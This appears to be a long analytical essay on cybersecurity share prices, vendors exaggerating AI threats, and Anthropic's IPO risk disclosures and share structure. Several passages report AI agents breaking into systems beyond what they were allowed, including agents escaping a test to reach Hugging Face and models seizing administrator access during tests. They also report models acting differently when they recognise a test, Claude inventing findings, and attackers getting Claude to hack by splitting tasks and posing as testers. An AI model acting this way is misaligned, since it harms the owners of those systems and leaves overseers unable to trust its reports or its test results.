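If CrowdStrike's shares had risen only as fast as its sales, they would have gained 28%. The other 78% comes from investors' expectations. On 4 December, investors were paying 173 times the profit that analysts expected CrowdStrike to make over the next twelve months, and 107 times for Palo Alto Networks. Prices like these make sense only if profits grow quickly for many years. Shares in 12 of the 17 companies in the German comparison had already passed the average price that analysts expected them to reach within a year.

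Customers' spending has grown much more slowly than either. Al Bawaba's *Recent AI hacks boost spending on cybersecurity* (2026) gives Gartner's forecast that worldwide spending on information security will rise by 12.5%, or about $27 billion, to $240 billion in 2026. Gartner's separate forecast for AI cybersecurity implies an increase of about $25 billion. If the AI spending is part of the total, spending on everything else will hardly grow.

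This fits Wedbush's view that companies are redistributing their security budgets, with more of the money now going to vendors that sell a broad range of products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are growing at least twice as fast as Gartner's total, so they must be taking business from others as well as sharing in the growth. But if Gartner's forecast is right, Wedbush goes too far in saying that budgets have not expanded. Budgets may also expand further, although organisations often cut planned increases when they set their budgets. In research by IBM, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the latest AI models could do, up from 64% in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year* (2026).

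SentinelOne's results suggest that money isn't the only limit on what customers buy. Its revenue grew by 22%, and subscriptions to its AI security products more than doubled, although software that protects individual computers still brings in more than any other product. MarketBeat's *SentinelOne Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that the chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, named time and attention when asked what held customers back. Security teams already busy repairing flaws can't install a new system every month.

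Investors have also put money into privately held cybersecurity companies. In one week in September, the data security company Cyera raised $400 million, and Island, which makes a secure web browser for businesses, raised the same amount at a $6.4 billion valuation. Island said its recurring revenue had doubled every year since 2022, so its growth began long before AI agents were breaking into computer systems.

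### Can anyone tie the gains to a particular attack?

Some security firms earn money from individual attacks. OpenAI paid CrowdStrike to help after the Hugging Face break-in, though neither company has published the fee. Blackpanda, which companies call after they have been hacked, told Al Bawaba that its cases doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Its income depends on actual incidents far more directly than Okta's does. But Blackpanda did not say how many of its cases involved AI, and a firm that sells emergency help has some incentive to report high demand.

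Share prices give a much weaker link between AI attacks and security companies' gains, partly because the size of the gain depends on the starting date. Privette's basket gained 121% from its April low to 2 November, but 64% from the start of January. The difference is the recovery from the earlier fall, when investors feared that AI would put the vendors out of business. Measuring from April counts that recovery as a profit from attacks.

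Two large companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also supplied 47 of the 64 percentage points gained by Privette's basket. The basket starts with the same number of shares in each company, which gives more weight to those with expensive shares. The First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity ETF, a security fund that holds many more companies, had gained nearly 40% by 30 October, while the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was up about 11%.

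Worries about AI and technology can move security companies' shares without any attack. On 16 October, SentinelOne was down 9% and Palo Alto Networks 7% as investors became nervous about how AI companies were financing themselves (Moadel, 2026, *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread*). Two weeks later, Fortinet cut its forecast for service revenue and its shares fell 20%. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell with it (Moadel, 2026, *Fortinet Tumbles 20% as Service Revenue Forecast Cut Overshadows Beat*).

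On 5 November CrowdStrike was down about 9%, in the sell-off described in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%* (Moadel, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 lost about 6% that day, so a share with a β of 1.2 would have fallen by about 7% from the market's fall alone. MarketWatch's *Why CrowdStrike and cybersecurity stocks got crunched in Thursday’s rout* (2026) lists a series of infrastructure hacks nicknamed "Black October" among the reasons for the fall, along with general gloom and news of AI competitors. Attacks may not lift security shares as expected when investors suspect that the vendors' products failed to stop them, or that the attacks will damage the whole economy.

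Company news often coincides with other events that affect share prices. CrowdStrike published record results on 23 November and offered to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion the same day, so nobody can separate the market's response to the sales from its response to the takeover offer. Zscaler's shares have followed CrowdStrike's since then, and most of Zscaler's improvement since October may reflect the offer rather than a change in demand for protection.

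Even without these problems, an event study of the Hugging Face attack would be difficult because the news came out in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and investors learned later that week or the next that OpenAI's agents were behind it. A researcher would have to choose which of the two days to study, and could get a different result for each.

Okta's rise may have little to do with attacks. Companies that use AI agents need to control which systems each agent can enter, just as they do for employees. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that agents could help more than double the market for identity security, to $60 billion within two years. Customers who buy Okta's products for this reason are paying to use AI safely. They are partly motivated by fear of accidents and break-ins, but they would need to manage agents' access even if no agent had ever attacked anyone.

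The gain from a higher share price goes to shareholders and isn't income for the company, but a higher price can let the company pay for acquisitions with fewer shares. CrowdStrike is paying for Zscaler entirely in its own shares, at 1.135 for each Zscaler share, according to *CrowdStrike Aktie*. If CrowdStrike's shares had been worth half as much, it would have needed twice as many to offer the same price.

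### Do security companies help to create the danger?

The security vendors work closely with the companies that built the models that broke into Hugging Face. CrowdStrike expanded its partnership with OpenAI in September. It now helps secure OpenAI's coding agents and is adding one of OpenAI's hacking models to its product. The same month, Palo Alto Networks launched a service that relies on several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

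A security vendor that refused such deals would hardly slow AI developers, because they earn far more from coding customers. It would also leave its own customers less protected than its rivals' customers.

The partnerships may matter more for their effect on what vendors are willing to say. CrowdStrike has been OpenAI's partner and supplier, and advised it after an accident. A company in that position knows a good deal about how carefully OpenAI works, but has commercial reasons not to criticise it publicly. There is no evidence that CrowdStrike has kept quiet about anything, but a customer who wants an independent opinion of a developer's safety might look elsewhere.

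Security firms also make tools that attackers can use. Rapid7 maintains Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that testers use to probe their clients' systems. It has a free version, which criminals can also download. Criminals used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating break-ins, so often that its owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft in going to court in 2023 to cut off the servers that supported them. Both tools are older than today's AI agents. They exist because a company can't tell whether its defences work until somebody tries to get past them, and vendors are now buying AI that can attack for the same reason. In November CrowdStrike acquired Dreadnode, which specialises in testing AI systems by attacking them.

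Supplying a tool that others misuse is very different from carrying out attacks to create demand for security services. The closest recent case to the second did not involve AI. In December 2025, two Americans pleaded guilty to extortion after using the BlackCat ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against several US companies in 2023. One had managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims at DigitalMint. According to the US Justice Department, one victim paid them about $1.2 million in bitcoin. The men profited from the ransom, not from fees for cleaning up the damage, and prosecutors did not charge either employer.

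## Do the sellers of protection exaggerate the danger?

Even without an attack, a security company can increase its sales by persuading customers that attacks are more likely or more damaging than they are. Such claims are hard for customers to check.

### Why buyers can't easily check

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious attack each year, and a vendor promises that its product will halve the risk. The company buys the product and goes five years without an attack. If the product works as promised, the chance of five quiet years is 77% (0.95 to the fifth power). If it does nothing, the chance is still 59%. The company has therefore learned little about whether it spent its money well. Economists call products like this *credence goods*, because buyers have to take their quality partly on trust even after using them.

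The vendor knows more, because with 1,000 such customers it would expect about 50 serious attacks a year if the product works and 100 if it doesn't, a difference too large to miss. But the vendor chooses which figures to publish. It also sees attacks on many companies, while each customer sees only its own, so customers often learn about the threat from the firms that sell protection against it.

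Asking customers what they fear doesn't settle whether sellers exaggerate the danger. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) describes a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey of 1,100 security leaders. In the survey, 38% of chief security officers named ransomware that uses AI as their top concern, but the survey offered no evidence that such attacks were happening. Some of these officers may have picked up the fear from vendors. Gooding writes for Socket, which is also a security company.

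### The 80% figure

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The paper came from a research programme at MIT's Sloan business school, and two of its four authors worked for the vendor Safe Security. They linked 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in their records (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors", and dated the attacks to 2023 and 2024.

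The researchers arrived at 2,272 attacks by listing criminal groups that they believed used AI and counting every attack by those groups. They did not establish that AI was used in each attack. As Gooding points out, they also never defined "AI-enabled". If a member of the LockBit gang once wrote an email with a chatbot, that could have been enough to count all 815 of LockBit's attacks as AI-enabled.

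The total is also wrong for this purpose. Another table in the paper lists the yearly attacks by ten gangs. Their attacks in 2024 alone add up to exactly 2,811, and those of the eight gangs labelled as AI users add up to exactly 2,272. The paper therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware gang. Its headline figure is the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks, which doesn't measure how common AI is in ransomware generally. The table's heading also labels all ten gangs "AI Associated", which would make the share 100%.

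The evidence for the labels was weak. For four of the eight gangs, which carried out 1,707 attacks between them, the researchers cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, but Gooding found that none of the advisories mentioned AI. For Akira, another of the eight, they cited a web page whose title predicted that the gang would begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the study covered. The source for FunkSec has "powered by AI" in its title, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks.

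Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said the claim about the gangs was untrue. He also noted that the researchers had described Emotet, a malicious program that had been gone for years, as driven by AI. They had also cited WannaCry, from 2017, as an AI-powered attack. Marcus Hutchins, who later criticised OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, said he had laughed at the paper's title and then even harder at its methodology.

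Safe Security had more ties to the paper than the title page shows. The title page names Vidit Baxi as the company's co-founder and Sharavanan Raajah as one of its researchers, but gives only MIT posts for the lead author, Michael Siegel. An undated Safe Security web page, *Technical Advisory Board*, lists Siegel as a member. Michael Coden, associate director of the MIT programme, sits on the company's board of advisors, according to The Decision Lab's *Michael Coden*, though he is not an author of the paper. Companies pay to take part in the programme.

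Safe Security sells software that uses AI to estimate a company's risk from cyberattacks. The paper recommends tools of this kind and cites one of Safe Security's own blog posts in support. Safe Security therefore stood to gain if readers believed the figure, and many readers would have trusted it more because it came from MIT. None of this shows that the authors knew the figure was wrong.

The figure circulated for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it "isn't theoretical" and came from real-world data. After Beaumont's criticism that autumn, MIT Sloan replaced its paper with a note saying it was being updated. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

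Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that criminals increasingly use AI in ransomware attacks, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places.

Other evidence from 2025 suggests that AI played a smaller role. Gooding cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which found that criminals were using AI to write deceptive emails and clone voices, but that malicious programs that used AI to run themselves were still laboratory demonstrations. Verizon's yearly study of breaches found that ransomware attackers mainly got in with stolen login details or through software flaws. Beaumont makes the same point in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, and attributes it to firms hired to respond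 to attacks.

An exaggeration like this can itself do harm. A company that spends its budget on defences against AI ransomware may put off requiring a second check at login, which would have stopped many of the actual attacks. The customer suffers the harm from that mistake after the vendor has already made the sale.

### Anthropic's account of a spying campaign

Anthropic had better evidence for its best-known warning of 2025, because the attackers had used its own product and it could read their requests. The company said in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

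The hackers had built a system that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings.

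Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale attack carried out mostly without human intervention. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic recommended that security teams experiment with AI for defence, and three months later began selling a tool for that purpose.

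Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest account in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said people had done the hardest part, which was building the system that directed Claude. He thought that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. The 80–90% figure therefore covers running the attacks but leaves out much of the skilled work that made them possible.

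Anthropic had also published a shorter summary under the same title, which at first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, and noted the correction on the page. The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more, which made the attack sound more alarming.

Critics complained mainly that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's report. Investigators usually publish *indicators of compromise*, traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems, such as the address of a server the attackers used. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* identifies their absence as the report's chief gap. Beaumont told his followers that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing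 security tools could already detect the techniques it described. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked what the AI had added. The report didn't show which tasks ordinary hacking tools could have done equally well, or how often people had to step in. Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology firms and research laboratories it had agreements with. Some outsiders may therefore have been able to check the account, but the public could not see their findings.

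No victim or government is known to have publicly confirmed the campaign since then. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists it as the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. But nearly every line of the entry cites the same reference, which seems to be Anthropic's own report, so the entry makes the claim look better supported without adding any evidence.

The account became more plausible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human directing them. The break-in showed that an attack run mostly by AI is possible, but the agents were newer models, so their success can't confirm what Claude did ten months earlier.

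Anthropic also changed how it reports such cases. Its September 2026 report described a Russia-linked group that had used Claude against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations, and this time included indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, although it still didn't give overall figures for misuse.

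Anthropic said that AI had carried out or coordinated a majority of the operations it described, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse", so that majority is weak evidence of how most criminals work.

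The same report also accuses Alibaba and other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models, and attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The accusation may well be correct, but Anthropic has a direct commercial interest in governments treating the copying of its product as a security threat.

### Was Mythos too dangerous to sell?

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview that the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity". CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* called that an overstatement, probably a big one. It accepted that Mythos would change how companies find and handle software flaws. But most of what security vendors sell, such as protection for computers, networks and logins, has little to do with finding flaws.

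Anthropic had also decided that the model was too good at hacking to release to the public. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported in May, in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, that other models had similar abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, was comparable in ability. The company AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

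The Institute, a government tester, found a rival's model to be about as good as Mythos. This weakens Anthropic's claim to be far ahead, and it limits what the company achieved by holding Mythos back, since criminals could soon pay for something similar. But the finding also supports Anthropic's warning about the danger, because the Institute would not have got this result if Anthropic had invented or inflated the ability.

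AISLE's result is harder to interpret. The company sells its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, so it gains if customers decide they don't need Mythos. Its test could still be sound, but the test's value depends on how much help the small models had. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (short blocks of code), of which ten are dangerously flawed, and a small model recognises every flawed function it is shown but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. The model gets a perfect score if testers show it only the ten flawed functions, but if it has to search the whole program, it also produces about 5,000 false alarms, and somebody must find the ten real flaws among them.

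The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's essay, considered a similar objection about GPT-5.5. He thought that giving the model the same budget and supporting software would have sped up the search for flaws but "fallen well short" of what Mythos achieved.

Schneier doubts that Anthropic restricted Mythos only out of caution. The model is very expensive to run, and he thinks the company didn't have the resources to offer it to everyone. In his view, the company "makes a virtue out of necessity" by presenting a shortage as a safety measure, and hinting at abilities without proving them is a good way to raise its valuation.

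Anthropic would have restricted Mythos in April whether it was short of computing power or really feared misuse, so that decision doesn't show which was the reason. Its strict limits on Fable 5, the public model it launched in June, are more informative. A company worried only about computing power would have had no reason to block hacking requests on a model it had the capacity to sell to everyone. This evidence favours real concern, but the limits also make restricted access more valuable, so it doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

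The complaint that Anthropic hinted at abilities without proving them is also less convincing than it was in April. Schneier himself mentions that Mozilla repaired flaws in Firefox, which indicates that the flaws were real.

Schneier was suspicious of the announcement, but wrote that it "contained an essential truth". Like the researchers The Economist interviewed, he expects AI to favour defenders eventually, after a more dangerous period.

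### Are warnings of catastrophe a form of advertising?

Some critics apply the same suspicion to developers' warnings that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers to make the harms their products already cause look small.

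This argument doesn't require anyone to lie. An executive who sincerely warns of a catastrophe also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and politicians that only the companies building it know how to control it. Laws against discrimination or fake images, which would cost the companies money now, then get less attention. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suspects that the executives saw how well the message worked and kept using it.

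Kayser-Bril also has some evidence from their behaviour. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a pause in building more powerful models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

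Neither point is conclusive. Someone can consistently want every company to pause but refuse to pause alone, because rivals that carried on would gain. Although the European Commission later tried to weaken the AI Act, the version that became law in 2024 included extra duties, absent from the Commission's 2021 proposal, for developers of the most capable general models. If the talk of catastrophe was meant to protect the leading developers from regulation, it partly failed in this case.

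The warnings are also much older than the products. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2018, researchers from several universities and organisations, including OpenAI, predicted that AI would make computer attacks cheaper and more common. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time. But a warning's age doesn't explain why companies repeat it, and a developer can put an old and sincere worry to commercial use.

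People who don't sell AI give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, leads the international review of AI risks. The review also describes the harm done by fake intimate images, so concern about future dangers need not mean neglecting present ones. Academics can gain attention and research money from a frightening forecast, but they don't earn more when a company buys a subscription.

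A public warning can also weaken the legal defense of the company that makes it. Before tobacco companies admitted that smoking was dangerous, they could tell a court that the science was uncertain. An AI developer that has spent years describing how its models might escape will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. California's attorney general has already called OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

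That attack happened three months after Kayser-Bril's article. It showed that AI agents can leave a test and break into a stranger's computers without being told to, which many people had thought was a danger for the distant future. It doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction, which would require many further steps. But regulators who prepare for agents like these are no longer putting a hypothetical danger ahead of a real one.

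### What evidence would convince a sceptic?

A warning that makes money for the seller can still be true, but it is hard for listeners to judge because the seller has a reason to give it either way. Suppose a customer thinks a new threat is equally likely to be serious or trivial, and expects vendors to warn about it 90% of the time if it is serious and 80% of the time if it is trivial. After hearing a warning, the customer should put the chance of a serious threat at only 53%. Other evidence that turns up 90% of the time when the threat is serious but only 5% of the time when it is trivial would raise that figure to 95%.

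Repairs are close to that second kind of evidence. An organisation that maintains software has to check a reported flaw before spending time on a repair, and it usually has no reason to flatter the company that found the flaw. Reports from victims are valuable for the same reason. Hugging Face described the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, so OpenAI can't have invented the attack for marketing. No victim has yet independently described the Chinese campaign of 2025.

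The most useful test of a statistic about AI attacks is whether someone else could repeat the count. They would need a definition of an AI attack, a list of the incidents and a total that includes attacks without AI. The MIT Sloan paper lacked a usable definition, which readers could have noticed without knowing about its connections to Safe Security.

Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight, but not full trust. Anthropic's statement that Claude had invented results made the attack sound less impressive, and a company that cared only about publicity might have left it out. But an advertiser might also admit one small weakness to make its other claims more believable.

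Critics should meet the same standard. AISLE has a product to promote, and many of the security firms whose staff mocked the MIT Sloan paper sell competing products. These interests are a good reason to ask how the critics reached their conclusions, but not proof that the conclusions are wrong.

The date of a claim also matters, because AI has improved quickly. Beaumont said in 2025 that he had never seen a ransomware incident driven by AI, and the evidence at the time largely supported him. A buyer who still relied on that remark at the end of 2026 could underestimate the danger as badly as the MIT Sloan paper overstated it.

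## How do investors gain, and can they gain from the harm itself?

Anthropic told investors that AI might endanger humanity in its prospectus of 26 October 2026, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Just over three weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares. An investor could have believed the warning and still bought, because company law limits what a shareholder can lose.

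### What a shareholder can lose

Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts or damages themselves, and there is no limit on what they can gain.

Suppose a company worth $100 million can release a product early. The release has a 90% chance of earning the owners another $50 million and a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people and bankrupting the company.

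| | Release goes well (90%) | Disaster (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | +$50m | −$1,000m | −$55m |
| Owners | +$50m | −$100m | +$35m |

Although the release is a bad gamble for society, it is a good one for the owners because the victims bear $900 million of the damage. If the company were worth $1 billion or more, the owners would have to pay for all the damage and would decide against the release.

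Limited liability therefore matters most when the damage is large compared with the company. Anthropic's market value was about $1.66 trillion on 4 December, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), so it could easily pay for the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Limited liability would spare its shareholders part of the cost only after a far larger disaster.

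Victims could collect less than a company's market value suggests, though, because a disaster would also destroy much of that value. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised over $100 billion more. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the company went bankrupt, people claiming damages would have to share what was left with its suppliers and lenders.

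Shareholders can also keep their gains by selling before a harm comes to light. Anthropic's founders and its larger shareholders must hold most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, and most other existing holders for up to 180 days. These rules exist mainly to prevent too many shares from being sold at once, but they also leave insiders exposed to any incident that surfaces in that time. Insiders could still sell before a harm that takes five years to appear.

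In the extreme case of human extinction, the choice of investment makes no difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds on thezvi, writes that the two "perform identically" if AI kills everyone. Fear of extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer a bond, a house or a rival's shares, because the investor would not be alive to benefit from any of them. A company's share price can therefore be high even if many people believe the company might help cause human extinction.

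### What Anthropic told its investors

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, according to an Associated Press article in Mint. They take up 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, write that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

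Anthropic's best-known sentence about the danger is more guarded than the headlines about it. The company reports that people inside and outside it have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the danger only briefly and plays it down to sound like a normal company.

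The more specific passages may be more useful to an investor. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it found to take administrator control, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also told investors that some models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test, which makes good test results less reassuring.

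The length of a prospectus's risk section is weak evidence of danger. Investors in the United States can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Anthropic used 69,800 words and Meta 15,600, but Mills also gives about 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't usually considered a threat to humanity.

A prospectus also covers harm to the public only as far as it might cost the company money. When Anthropic discusses a model that helps a criminal, it describes the risk of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. In terms of the formula from the first section, investors learn about sH, the part of the damage that reaches the company, and much less about H, the total damage. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects to this gap and argues that AI needs a second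 prospectus for everybody else.

Investors can't avoid all of these risks by spreading their money across several developers. If a serious incident at one developer hurt the whole industry, as Anthropic warned, someone who owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could lose on all three at once.

### How investors received the warning

By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as the company was offering, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Anthropic increased the number of shares by almost a fifth, to 980 million, and set the price at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78.

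Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November under the symbol ANT. They closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The next day they fell by more than 10%. By 25 November they had fallen as low as $73.85, finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) reports. On 4 December they closed at a record $126.00, 52% above the offer price.

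The fall in Anthropic's shares in the first week probably had little to do with existential risk, since investors had been able to read the prospectus for more than three weeks. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) links the fall to a wider sell-off of AI shares. *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (Reuters, 2026) notes that many investors treat Anthropic as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, and news about the industry can easily outweigh news about the company.

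In The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, James Ooi of the brokerage Tiger Brokers said the filing's risk disclosures would help in the long run because they showed that managers knew about the risks. According to the article, investors might at first demand a higher return from AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren saw the same disclosures as a reason for regulators to look more closely before ordinary savers became exposed.

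Investors in the sale may have thought the risks were serious but expected growth to make up for them, or expected other people to bear the worst losses. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times its level a year earlier, and growth like that can justify a high price even for an investor who sees a real chance of losing everything.

### Who controls the votes?

Investors who think Anthropic is too careful or too careless can do little about it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share, three of which carry no right to the company's money.

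| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
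| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote even if the company issues new shares. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. They lose the 50.1% once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

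The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trustees include former US central bank head Ben Bernanke and the head of a large health charity. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to governing a company but not specifically to judging AI safety.

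This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to cut safety spending, but it protects the founders equally well from shareholders who want more safety. The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held about 245 million Class A shares in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They would be worth about $31 billion at the December price. Like the other founders, he has pledged to give away 80% of his holding, which would leave him about $6 billion.

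Shareholders still have some influence through the share price. Anthropic will probably have to raise more money to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power it needs. If investors thought an incident had damaged its prospects, Anthropic would have to give up a larger share of the company for each dollar it raised. This pressure works only to the extent that investors expect a harm to reduce the company's value.

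### Do share prices reflect AI risks?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested across the American market whether investors in general take AI risks into account, which one company's shares can't show. In finance, a risk is *priced* when investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it.

Shen began with 387,051 articles that The Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025, and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. A statistical program grouped words that tend to appear together, which produced 18 recurring topics, and Shen kept the 14 that clearly concerned AI risks. She matched these to an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and so obtained a daily measure of how much news there was about each of four types of risk:

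- privacy and security
- misinformation
- criminal and other malicious use
- harm to jobs, society and the environment

Shen next estimated how strongly each share's price moved when news of one type unexpectedly increased, a measure similar to the β in an event study. She then compared the later returns of the most sensitive shares with those of the least sensitive.

Of the four types of risk, only misinformation had a reliable effect on returns. After adjustment for other known influences, the shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive ones, or about 6% to 7% a year. The extra return was statistically significant in all 30 versions of the main test.

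The misinformation measure peaked mostly on news about regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that AI policy is becoming clearer. Shares that do well when policy becomes clearer do badly when it is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. On this reading, investors cared about what governments would do about AI, and the study provides little evidence about the damage done by false information.

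The extra return also appeared in the years before ChatGPT. That makes a fluke less likely, but it also means the measure may reflect uncertainty about government policy in general.

The missing premium for malicious use also doesn't prove that investors ignore hacking. A break-in at one company can lower its share price without raising the return that investors demand, because they can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. The news articles produced no usable measure for failures of AI systems themselves, the type closest to agents escaping from a test. The articles end in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange at the time.

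### Investors with stakes on both sides

Some investors that own part of an AI developer also sell protection against attacks, or own part of a company that does. Anthropic named only Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as significant outside shareholders, so the figures for the investment funds come from press reports collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

| Investor | Stake in AI developers | Security business or investments |
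|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | Owns the security companies Wiz and Mandiant |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | Sells threat detection and other security tools to its cloud customers |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025; also bought Anthropic shares | Security sales passed $20bn a year by early 2023 |
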